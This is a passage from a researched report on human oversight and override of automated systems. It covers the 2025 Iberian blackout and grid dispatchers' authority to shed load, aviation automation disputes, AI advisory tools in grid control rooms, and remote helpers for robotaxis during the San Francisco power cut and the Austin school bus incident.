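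Factory workers face the same pressure when a stop scraps a batch or holds up a line. An employer can reduce it by promising in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and by keeping that promise after the first expensive false alarm. The employer should also authorize someone whose bonus doesn't depend on output to stop production. RTS 6 moves in this direction by requiring that a risk function independent of the trader also monitor trading and have the power to challenge the trader.

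Anyone who suspects danger should be able to stop the system, but only a few people should be able to restart it, and only after they have found the cause or isolated the faulty part. Knight's technicians changed seven working servers while the market was open and the router was still trading. If they had disconnected the router first, their wrong guess about the cause would have delayed the restart but led to no further trades.

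## Overriding a system that cannot simply be stopped

Knight Capital could have disconnected its router and lost some business. Control-room staff cannot safely switch off a whole power grid, because supply has to match demand at every moment and a full shutdown would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent. They can change how the grid runs, or cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, which is called load shedding.

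### Who does what on a grid

Automatic equipment handles events that happen in seconds, and people handle most of those that happen over minutes and hours. The times below are typical of continental Europe.

| Action | Who or what does it | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited line | Protection relay | About a tenth of a second |
| Hold the voltage at a power station | The station's own regulator | A few seconds or less |
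| Shed load when frequency falls from 50 to 49 hertz | Relays in substations | Under a second |
| Replace lost generation | Reserve plants that respond to frequency, then to a central signal | 30 seconds for the first, about five minutes for the second |
| Connect or disconnect lines and voltage-control equipment | Staff, or automatic controllers in some countries | Around a minute by hand |
| Shed load by hand | Staff, directly or by calling local networks | Minutes |
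| Redispatch (order power stations to change their output) | Staff | Minutes if a station is running, an hour or more if it has to start |

Frequency falls when the whole grid is short of generation. Voltage varies more locally and depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing. Staff can lower the voltage by connecting a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power.

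### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026 and summarised its findings in ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

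Voltage in Spain had been fluctuating noticeably since about 10:30. The evening before, a generating unit in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule. After security checks in the morning, Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, decided that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day (ENTSO-E, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, 2025).

At 12:03 control room staff saw power and voltage start to swing. The swings lasted about five minutes, and a second, slower set began at 12:19. Spanish and French staff followed an agreed protocol for such events. They cut Spain's exports to France and fixed the flow on the direct-current link between the countries. They also reconnected lines to strengthen the connections within the Spanish grid, and the swings died away both times.

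The same measures left many lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Staff had also disconnected several shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings. Once the voltage began climbing, they connected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28. They had also asked for another thermal power station to help control voltage, but the quickest one available needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025).

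At 12:32 the voltage was below 420 kilovolts and the grid looked calm.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising across Spain, at one substation from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
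| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Each loss therefore pushed the voltage higher, and the higher voltage made more plants disconnect.

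Automatic load shedding is designed for a shortage of generation, so it didn't help in the Iberian blackout, even though it worked as designed. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines further. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, as reported in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, this may even have added to the voltage surge.

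### The missing means of control

The panel found no single cause. Several of the factors it identified were means of controlling voltage that Spain lacked, or had but could not use in time:

- Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When about 500 megawatts of large plants reduced output after 12:32, they also stopped absorbing part of it.
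- Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules asked of them. They had to meet the target only 75 percent of the time, and missing it cost them nothing.
- Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants could disconnect at 435 or 440. Some had protection set lower still.

Control room staff also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reports. Rooftop solar systems were mostly invisible to them. When the transformer at Granada disconnected, the overvoltage was not on its transmission side. The voltage there was only 417.9 kilovolts, well within the Spanish limit, so a dispatcher watching that side for a breach would have seen none.

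The voltage surge that blacked out two countries did not count as a voltage violation under Europe's incident classification, according to a section of the final report reproduced in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). A violation has to last more than 30 seconds to count, and the voltage was above 440 kilovolts for 16 seconds.

Red Eléctrica denies fault, and its reply to the panel (Red Eléctrica, 2026) attributed the blackout to the swings, wrongful disconnections and generators that fell short of their voltage duties. The panel said it did not intend to assign liability. Even on its own account, Red Eléctrica's planning had a weakness. Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that its daily calculations always assumed that every generator would meet its obligations. In process-plant terms, this gave a protection layer a zero probability of failure on demand, even though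 the operator had months of voltage trouble as evidence to the contrary. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes technicians reporting irregularities as early as January.

### Was it a workable assignment?

The time-budget method from the section on handovers suggests that staff could have connected at most two more reactors in the last minute. They had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large disconnection. A few minutes earlier, they had connected five reactors in about two minutes, when they already knew what they wanted to do. To connect two more in 57 seconds, they would have had to spot the rise at once, know that it was different from the others that morning, and spend no time deciding.

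So a person could not have done this job at 12:32, and a better display alone would not have changed that. The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors. France already has it on roughly half of its comparable equipment, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute. EPRI also describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse.

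The half hour before is harder to judge. Staff had time, and the measures they chose stopped the swings. But EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Staff switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours, and in one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors and connected five lines. The software that warns dispatchers what could go wrong next typically runs every five to 15 minutes, so anyone switching that fast is working from an outdated forecast. EPRI notes that no public report shows which tools the Spanish control room had or what they displayed.

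The panel's simulations suggest that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. People could have arranged that reserve hours earlier by keeping more of the suitable power stations running. It is reasonable to give a person this duty, as long as they are allowed to spend the money it requires.

### Responsibility without authority

Recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica and a local network operator suggest that dispatchers were considering cost. EPRI, which heard the recordings, reports that staff knew the south was short of plants able to control voltage and cited the market's merit order, in which cheaper plants run first, as an obstacle to getting more. Nobody on the recordings discussed whether staff could, or believed they could, override that order. EPRI also asks why nobody brought back hydroelectric plants, which start much faster than gas ones.

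Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for this review, and Endesa supplied the recordings. Both own power stations, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the control room. EPRI worked from the panel's earlier factual report, not the final one. The recordings don't show whether the dispatchers lacked authority or only thought they did, but either would affect a dispatcher in much the same way.

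In the 1980s David Woods, who studied mode errors, called this position a double bind of responsibility and authority. He was writing about expert systems, the advisory software of the time, which proposed a solution to the user. The user was responsible for the result but had few practical ways to steer the machine towards a different solution. Woods warned that people in this position may end up accepting everything the machine proposes or ignoring it altogether. Market rules can create the same bind without any machine. A dispatcher who must keep the voltage safe, but must also justify using each expensive plant, will tend to wait for stronger evidence than the danger warrants.

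North American rules are meant to remove the bind. NERC, whose reliability standards became mandatory in the United States in 2007, requires transmission operators to act, or instruct others to act, to keep their area reliable. Recipients must comply unless doing so would be unsafe, break the law or exceed the limits of their equipment. An earlier version of the rule referred to "clear decision-making authority" to take whatever actions were needed. Operators must also have a plan for shedding load manually, quickly enough for the emergency it is meant to address.

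### Protecting people who cut off customers

Formal authority to override a system may not be enough when using it means blacking out a city. In Ohio in 2003, the operators didn't know they had to consider cutting power because their alarms had failed. The task force that investigated concluded that, by the late stages, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider blackout.

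By a rough calculation, the blackout cost far more than shedding load would have. Suppose the cut had lasted two hours and cost customers $10,000 for each megawatt-hour they went without, or $30 million in all. Estimates of the blackout's cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. At $6 billion, shedding load was worthwhile if it had more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing the blackout. Few dispatchers would act on odds that low, because people would see the cost of the cut but not the loss it avoided, as with stopping a trading system. Several hundred thousand people would also know who had turned off their power.

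In its eighth recommendation, the task force called on legislators and regulators to protect operators, both companies and individuals, from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. It also called on them to state publicly that shedding load under those guidelines is not a sign of operator failure.

The recommendation's later history is patchy. A 2006 U.S. Department of Energy progress report lists "Authorities in U.S. and Canada" as responsible for it, but names particular bodies for most of the others. NYSRC (2007), New York's reliability council, noted progress on all 46 recommendations, though progress could mean very little. The 2005 law that made reliability standards mandatory contains no general immunity for shedding load. Protection in the United States comes mostly from state law and from utilities' terms of service, which often limit their liability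 to gross negligence or worse.

A winter storm tested that arrangement in Texas in February 2021. Power stations froze, and dispatchers at ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 megawatts. ERCOT said the grid had been less than five minutes from total collapse. The cuts lasted for days in freezing weather, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive within weeks, and thousands of people sued.

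In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that ERCOT had sovereign immunity. The companies that carried out its orders got less protection. In 2025 the court dismissed nuisance claims against them but let the plaintiffs try again to plead gross negligence. Much of the anger was about unprepared power stations and power cuts that failed to rotate between neighbourhoods, so the litigation was not simply a punishment for shedding load. Still, a dispatcher who followed the case would learn that her employer's immunity took two years to establish and depended on one vote.

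An employer can provide some of the protection that legislators have not by extending its written promise about good-faith stops to load shedding. The promise should also cover the dispatcher's legal costs and state that she can shed load without a manager's prior permission.

### Who should have the last word

Giving dispatchers authority over other people doesn't settle whether they should have it over machines. On a grid, protection relays already respond to short circuits automatically, and nobody proposes letting a person veto them. The dispute is about slower or less certain cases, and it has gone on longest in aviation.

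The argument for letting a person override the system is that designers cannot foresee everything. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software that relied on a single faulty sensor kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. Supporters of soft limits also cite the China Airlines fall of 1985, when the crew recovered by pulling up harder than the aircraft was designed to withstand. The recovery bent the aircraft, but they survived, and a hard limit might have prevented them from pulling up that hard.

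The argument for following the machine over the person is that it is faster and has information the person doesn't. In 2002, as two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany, one crew received an instruction to climb from its collision-avoidance system. An air traffic controller, who didn't know about that instruction, told the crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, while the other aircraft also descended, following its own system's instruction. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard them died.

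Toshiyuki Inagaki proposes that authority should depend on the time available, using the example of an engine alarm during take-off. In his analysis, the pilot should decide while the aircraft is well below the speed at which it can no longer stop on the runway, because there is time to judge whether the alarm is real. Just before that speed, hesitation is dangerous, and it may be better for the machine to decide. Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft normally block commands that would exceed certain limits, while Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier but lets the pilot exceed its limits by applying more force.

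Inagaki's reasoning suits voltage control well. A machine should connect reactors when voltage climbs by 15 kilovolts in a minute, and people should decide which power stations to run tomorrow. But the reasoning leaves out a problem that Iberia exposed. The relays there disconnected solar plants to protect them, and each disconnection made things worse for the grid. Before giving a machine final authority, somebody has to ask whose losses it is designed to prevent and check its settings. For this reason, the panel recommends that grid operators verify generators' protection settings.

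### Designing the override

When a machine acts within a second, nobody can confirm or cancel each action, so an override has to be a standing instruction, given in advance, that changes what the machine may do. The table applies five design choices to a hypothetical scheme that automatically switches a region's shunt reactors.

| Design choice | How it could work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
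| Partial override | A dispatcher holds one reactor out of the scheme, and the others keep responding | Several holds together leave too little capacity |
| Confirmation | To disable the whole scheme, she must enter how much capacity will remain | She copies the number from the screen without thinking |
| Time limit | A hold ends after 30 minutes unless she renews it | The reactor comes back while a technician is working on it |
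| Reversal | One command restores the settings from before the override | The grid has changed, and the old settings are no longer safe |
| Logging | The system records who overrode it, why, and what it would otherwise have done | Staff avoid justified overrides because the log could be used against them |

The time limit is the most useful of these for a grid because people forget overrides at shift changes, but it must never replace a physical lock on equipment that someone is touching. A hard limit on the total capacity that staff can hold out would deal with the first problem. The log needs a rule about who may read it. If managers use it only after accidents, it will serve only as evidence against dispatchers. Reviewing ordinary overrides every month would also show when a dispatcher was right and the scheme was badly set.

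Load shedding is only partly reversible. A dispatcher can reconnect a district in minutes, but she can't undo the harm caused by hours without heating or a ventilator. It therefore makes sense to confirm long before an emergency which customers are on the load-shedding list, and to ask the dispatcher for as few confirmations as possible during one.

### AI advice in the control room

Grid operators have so far used AI mainly to advise staff, and mostly on slower tasks. The Dutch-German operator TenneT has tested a tool that proposes ways to rearrange substation connections to relieve overloaded lines the next day, and staff choose among them. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of generative AI to read and summarise equipment outage reports, which engineers otherwise search by hand.

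Reliability bodies want human operators to keep making the decisions for now. NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats these tools as support for operators, and NERC's standards require certified people at the control desks. The EU's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, which means it requires human oversight. These rules settle who is responsible, but a dispatcher who receives a recommendation every minute and has no time to check it is still in the position Woods described.

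AI could help with one difficulty from that morning in Spain. A fast model might estimate within seconds the effect of 17 disconnected reactors, while conventional studies take minutes. But its estimate would be only as good as its data on the grid, and in Spain those data would have lacked the rooftop solar systems and the true settings of many relays. EPRI describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil that cut off about 30 million people after one line disconnected. The operator's models had misrepresented how wind and solar plants would behave, so its staff did not know the grid was at risk. An AI adviser trained on those models would probably have missed the risk too.

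A grid company can test for this before it relies on the advice. It can replay past disturbances, including ones that were not in the model's training data, and count how often the recommended action would have made matters worse. It should then give dispatchers a mix of good and bad recommendations in a simulator, at the pace of a real emergency, and count how many of the bad ones they reject.

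## Supervising many vehicles from a distance

Someone who helps driverless cars remotely moves from one vehicle to another, often within seconds, and usually knows nothing about a vehicle until its request appears on her screen, whereas a grid dispatcher follows one network for a whole shift.

Remote help takes two forms. In remote assistance, the helper advises a vehicle that still drives itself, while in remote driving the helper steers, brakes or accelerates it. Few Americans knew about either until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, is based on their answers.

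### From request to reply

In an example from the newsletter Changing Lanes, traffic cones narrow two lanes to one, but some have fallen over. A human driver would slow down, take in the overall pattern and watch the cars ahead. The driving software may have low confidence about which lane is open, so it sends a request.

Companies differ in what prompts a request for remote help. Waymo's cars send requests even in some situations they could handle confidently. May Mobility's vehicles need approval for anything outside pre-approved behaviours, and Tesla's passengers can call for help. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before asking for help. The work also changes as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent.

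Waymo's system passes each request to an available helper with the right certification. Companies differ in what they show their helpers. Zoox's helpers see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, along with what the software plans to do next. Motional's helpers see the view from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing inside the cabin.

Helpers may answer a question, approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path. They also respond after collisions. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a helper called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

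Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that Aurora's helpers cannot drive its trucks, and most of the other companies gave similar assurances. Tesla is the main exception. Its helpers can nudge a car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had filed a crash report classified as a remote operator collision. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

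The vehicle's software then checks the advice and may delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

If the link fails, the vehicle has to reach a safe state on its own. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find somewhere suitable to pull over, and Aurora's trucks are supposed to leave the freeway safely. These are minimal-risk manoeuvres like those in a Level 3 car, except that nobody is in the driving seat to move the vehicle afterwards.

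### Seventy helpers, three thousand vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, which averages only about 8 miles per vehicle per hour around the clock. Many vehicles must therefore have been parked or charging at any moment, so there were fewer than 43 active vehicles per helper.

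Markey also asked how long signals take to travel between vehicle and helper.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, helpers in the US | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, helpers abroad | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 to the helper, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
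| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4.7 metres at 35 mph and 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. The shorter distance is a good reason for the limit. Tesla is one of the two companies that gave no delay figures.

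In remote assistance, the network usually adds less delay than the human helper. A helper who takes five seconds to look and answer adds 20 times as much delay as the link to the Philippines. Waymo's figure for the time from request to reply, "a matter of seconds", is only an average. It would be more useful to know how long vehicles wait for a full reply, especially at the busiest times.

All seven companies refused to say how often helpers intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it would reveal little about how well the cars drive, because the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. That is a fair point about the software, but whether 70 people are enough depends on how many requests there are and how long each one occupies a helper.

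### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote helper before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

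This time Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited for replies in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

After a city hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That figure may count some cars more than once, since Waymo's whole fleet, in six cities, was only about twice that size. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews removed at least two themselves. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

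The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and in one case city staff waited almost an hour for a response. This delayed the people best placed to tell Waymo which cars were blocking an ambulance. At the hearing, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many vehicles it had per helper, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

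Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that companies may be poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays compound. Some of Waymo's cars were blocking each other, so helpers may have needed to free one particular car before others could move. A system that treats every car separately has no basis for putting that car first. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane while it waits for help should be called Level 4.

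Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, and has introduced a form of triage for operational problems. The first change reduces requests by removing some human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars were usually right without them.

### How many helpers are enough?

A simple calculation shows how a queue like this forms, using 3,000 vehicles on the road, 70 helpers, and 30 seconds of a helper's time per request. The fleet and staff sizes match Waymo's, but the time per request is invented.

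helpers needed = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × 30 / 3,600

| Requests per vehicle-hour | Requests per second | Helpers needed | Result with 70 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 25 | 45 are free on average |
| 2.8 | 2.33 | 70 | Nobody is ever free, and queues form |
| 6 | 5 | 150 | The backlog at first grows by about 2.7 requests a second |

On an ordinary day, if each vehicle independently sends an average of one request an hour, the number of busy helpers averages 25, with a standard deviation of 5. The company would then hardly ever need more than 40 of the 70 helpers.

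But a power cut affects many vehicles at once, so their requests are no longer independent. Suppose each vehicle sends six requests in one bad hour and about 0.8 an hour for the rest of the day. The daily average is still one an hour. A manager who looked only at that average would conclude that the company could cut staff, even though it was 80 helpers short in the bad hour.

The queue eventually levels off because a vehicle waiting for a reply doesn't send another request. Once 1,600 vehicles have stopped, the other 1,400 send 2.33 requests a second, which is as many as 70 helpers can answer. In this example, about 1,000 vehicles have stopped after ten minutes, and the number then rises more slowly towards 1,600. A chart of the queue would look stable at that point, even though more than half the fleet would be standing still and each stopped vehicle would be waiting about 11 minutes for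 help.

In the model, every vehicle stops while it waits, and any helper can take any request. Real vehicles resolve many requests themselves, which shortens the queue. However, Waymo's 70 helpers include specialists who deal with collisions and the police, and a traffic jam can trap vehicles that don't need help.

To keep up with six requests per vehicle-hour, the company would need at least 150 helpers, replies that took no more than 14 seconds, or no more than 1,400 vehicles on the road. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues for a way to add staff quickly in a power cut or earthquake. On-call staff would have to log in within minutes to make much difference here.

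Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. In the example, a company doing this would have to withdraw 1,600 vehicles, as many as would otherwise end up stopped. But it could park them at the kerb instead of leaving them in junctions, provided it acted before they joined the queue.

### The school bus in Austin

Faster replies would cost the company less than either of the other changes, but they give helpers less time to look. Waymo measures its helpers on correctness and handling time. A mistaken one-word answer in Austin, Texas, shows how much can depend on a helper's reply, though nobody has established that haste caused the mistake.

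At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, a helper in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it, but nobody crashed.

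This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary and does not give a probable cause. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

Markey's office asked whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's overseas staff could hold a foreign licence instead, but this helper worked in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have mattered. It would be more useful to know what the helper's screen showed, how long the helper looked at it, and how many requests the helper had already answered that hour.

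Waymo had already had trouble with school buses. It designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 release, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the helper's mistake.

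On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). These counts do not separate incidents that involved a helper from those caused by the software alone. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations depend on somebody catching the car. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while Atlanta relies on witnesses.

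Waymo could have reduced the risk while it looked for a lasting fix. Austin's school district asked it to suspend service at pickup and drop-off times, but Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to keep them away from school buses.

### Can a vehicle reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. This is believable for some kinds of advice. If a helper suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, the software can wait.

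In Austin, the car had much less basis for rejecting the human's answer. It had requested help determining whether the bus's signals were active, presumably because its software could not tell reliably. The same problem arises whenever a vehicle needs help interpreting something, such as a police officer's gesture or an improvised road closure. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, objects to the companies' suggestion that helpers have no responsibility for safety. The Austin incident supports his objection, because the car had stopped correctly and drove on after a person gave it the wrong answer.

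According to Waymo's recall report, cars passing a school bus could still detect pedestrians and avoid collisions. A child already in the road would therefore probably have been safer than the helper's answer alone implies. But a child who ran out from behind the bus might have appeared too late for any car to stop.

Designers can make the reply safer by considering the consequences of each wrong answer. If the helper wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits until the bus leaves, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. The software could therefore keep the car stopped after a "No" unless its own sensors also show that the signals are off, or a second helper agrees. However, a second helper looking at the same picture might make the same mistake, and would take up staff time that is scarce in a surge.

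A vehicle's software can also reject too much advice. Before Waymo explained the San Francisco backlog, Smith speculated that the helpers might have been getting through but that the cars' software was rejecting all their suggestions. A company that makes its software stricter to prevent another incident like the one in Austin may have more cars stuck in the road.

Although the companies stress that the software is responsible for the driving, helpers can still be penalized for mistakes. Waymo told Markey that it immediately decertifies a helper who makes one and requires retraining before they return. May Mobility dismisses helpers whose errors are severe or persist after coaching. Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures. Aurora's approach is the most likely to reveal a misleading screen. Automatic decertification gives helpers a reason to hide mistakes,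 and it puts them close to Elish's moral crumple zone because they are the first to be penalized despite having no official responsibility for safety.

Working conditions also differ. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get ten minutes off for every 75 they work. Most vigilance research concerns people who watch for rare signals, so it applies only partly to helpers who answer a stream of requests. Their job is more like approving an AI agent's actions, where people refused fewer dangerous commands as they handled more requests.

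### The companies' case

Waymo's best argument is the crash record it reported to Markey: over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Although the analysis is Waymo's own, it is strong evidence that the cars and helpers together are safe in ordinary driving, because it would include any serious crash that a helper caused.

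However, the count leaves out delayed ambulances and cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. By Koopman's rough estimate, Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Their overall crash record could still be far better, since school buses are a tiny part of driving. An average over millions of miles is also a poor guide to a city-wide emergency, for the same reason that an average request rate is.

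Waymo also had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company's practices followed industry guidelines. San Francisco's power cut came in December of that year. An audit of normal operations can reveal poor training or missing procedures, but it is unlikely to show what happens when thousands of requests arrive at once.

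### California's rules and Wansley's proposals

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules. Several of them address problems seen in San Francisco and Austin.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | What it may leave unsolved |
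|---|---|---|
| Companies must respond to emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds | City staff waited almost an hour | Vehicles can still wait for helpers |
| Officials can close an area electronically, and companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles out | Cars blocked fire crews | A stuck vehicle may be unable to leave |
| Remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing and training standards | A helper misjudged a school bus | A trained helper can still be overloaded |
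| Companies must report when vehicles become immobilised | Waymo would not say how long its cars blocked traffic | Reports come after the event |
| Police can issue a notice to the company for a moving violation | A driverless car has no driver to ticket | Someone has to see the violation |
| The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, location, speed or operation in bad weather | A fleet can outgrow its support staff | The DMV needs to know how busy helpers are |

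The California DMV's summary mentions no minimum number of helpers and no limit on how long a vehicle may wait for one. A fixed ratio of helpers to vehicles would be a crude rule, since a fleet that sends six requests per vehicle-hour needs six times the staff of one that sends a single request. The department changed its definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers to match SAE's after companies objected to its draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

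There are no equivalent federal standards. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and says he is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before accidents happen but to leave companies free to decide how to manage them. His article *Backroom Drivers* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*, 2026) proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing, which electronically closes an area to driverless vehicles.

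An adversarial audit could add a test request showing a school bus with partly hidden lights to a helper's queue during a busy hour, and record the answer without sending it to a real car. An emergency simulation could send the company's staff five requests a second and measure how long the queue becomes. Companies could let a regulator run both tests without publishing figures they consider trade secrets, so the tests are more practical than waiting for companies to disclose those figures.

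California already has a form of emergency geofencing. A company has two minutes to instruct its vehicles, but how soon they leave depends on whether they can move. In the staffing example, a vehicle in the queue waits about 11 minutes for a helper. A company that expects to clear a street for a fire engine therefore needs vehicles that can leave without a helper's approval, and staff nearby who can move the ones that can't.

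## Assigning legal blame and financial loss

Waymo withdraws a remote helper's certification after a mistake. A court can impose much harsher penalties on an overseer, and jurors and lawmakers bring the public's ideas about blame to these decisions.

### Whom people blame

Awad et al. (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In the shared-control cars, either a human or a machine was the main driver, and the other was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the human more.

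This gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which recruited paid online workers, but less than 3 points in the fifth, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction was the same in 33 of 40 demographic groups, so the bias is probably real, but it may be small among the general public.

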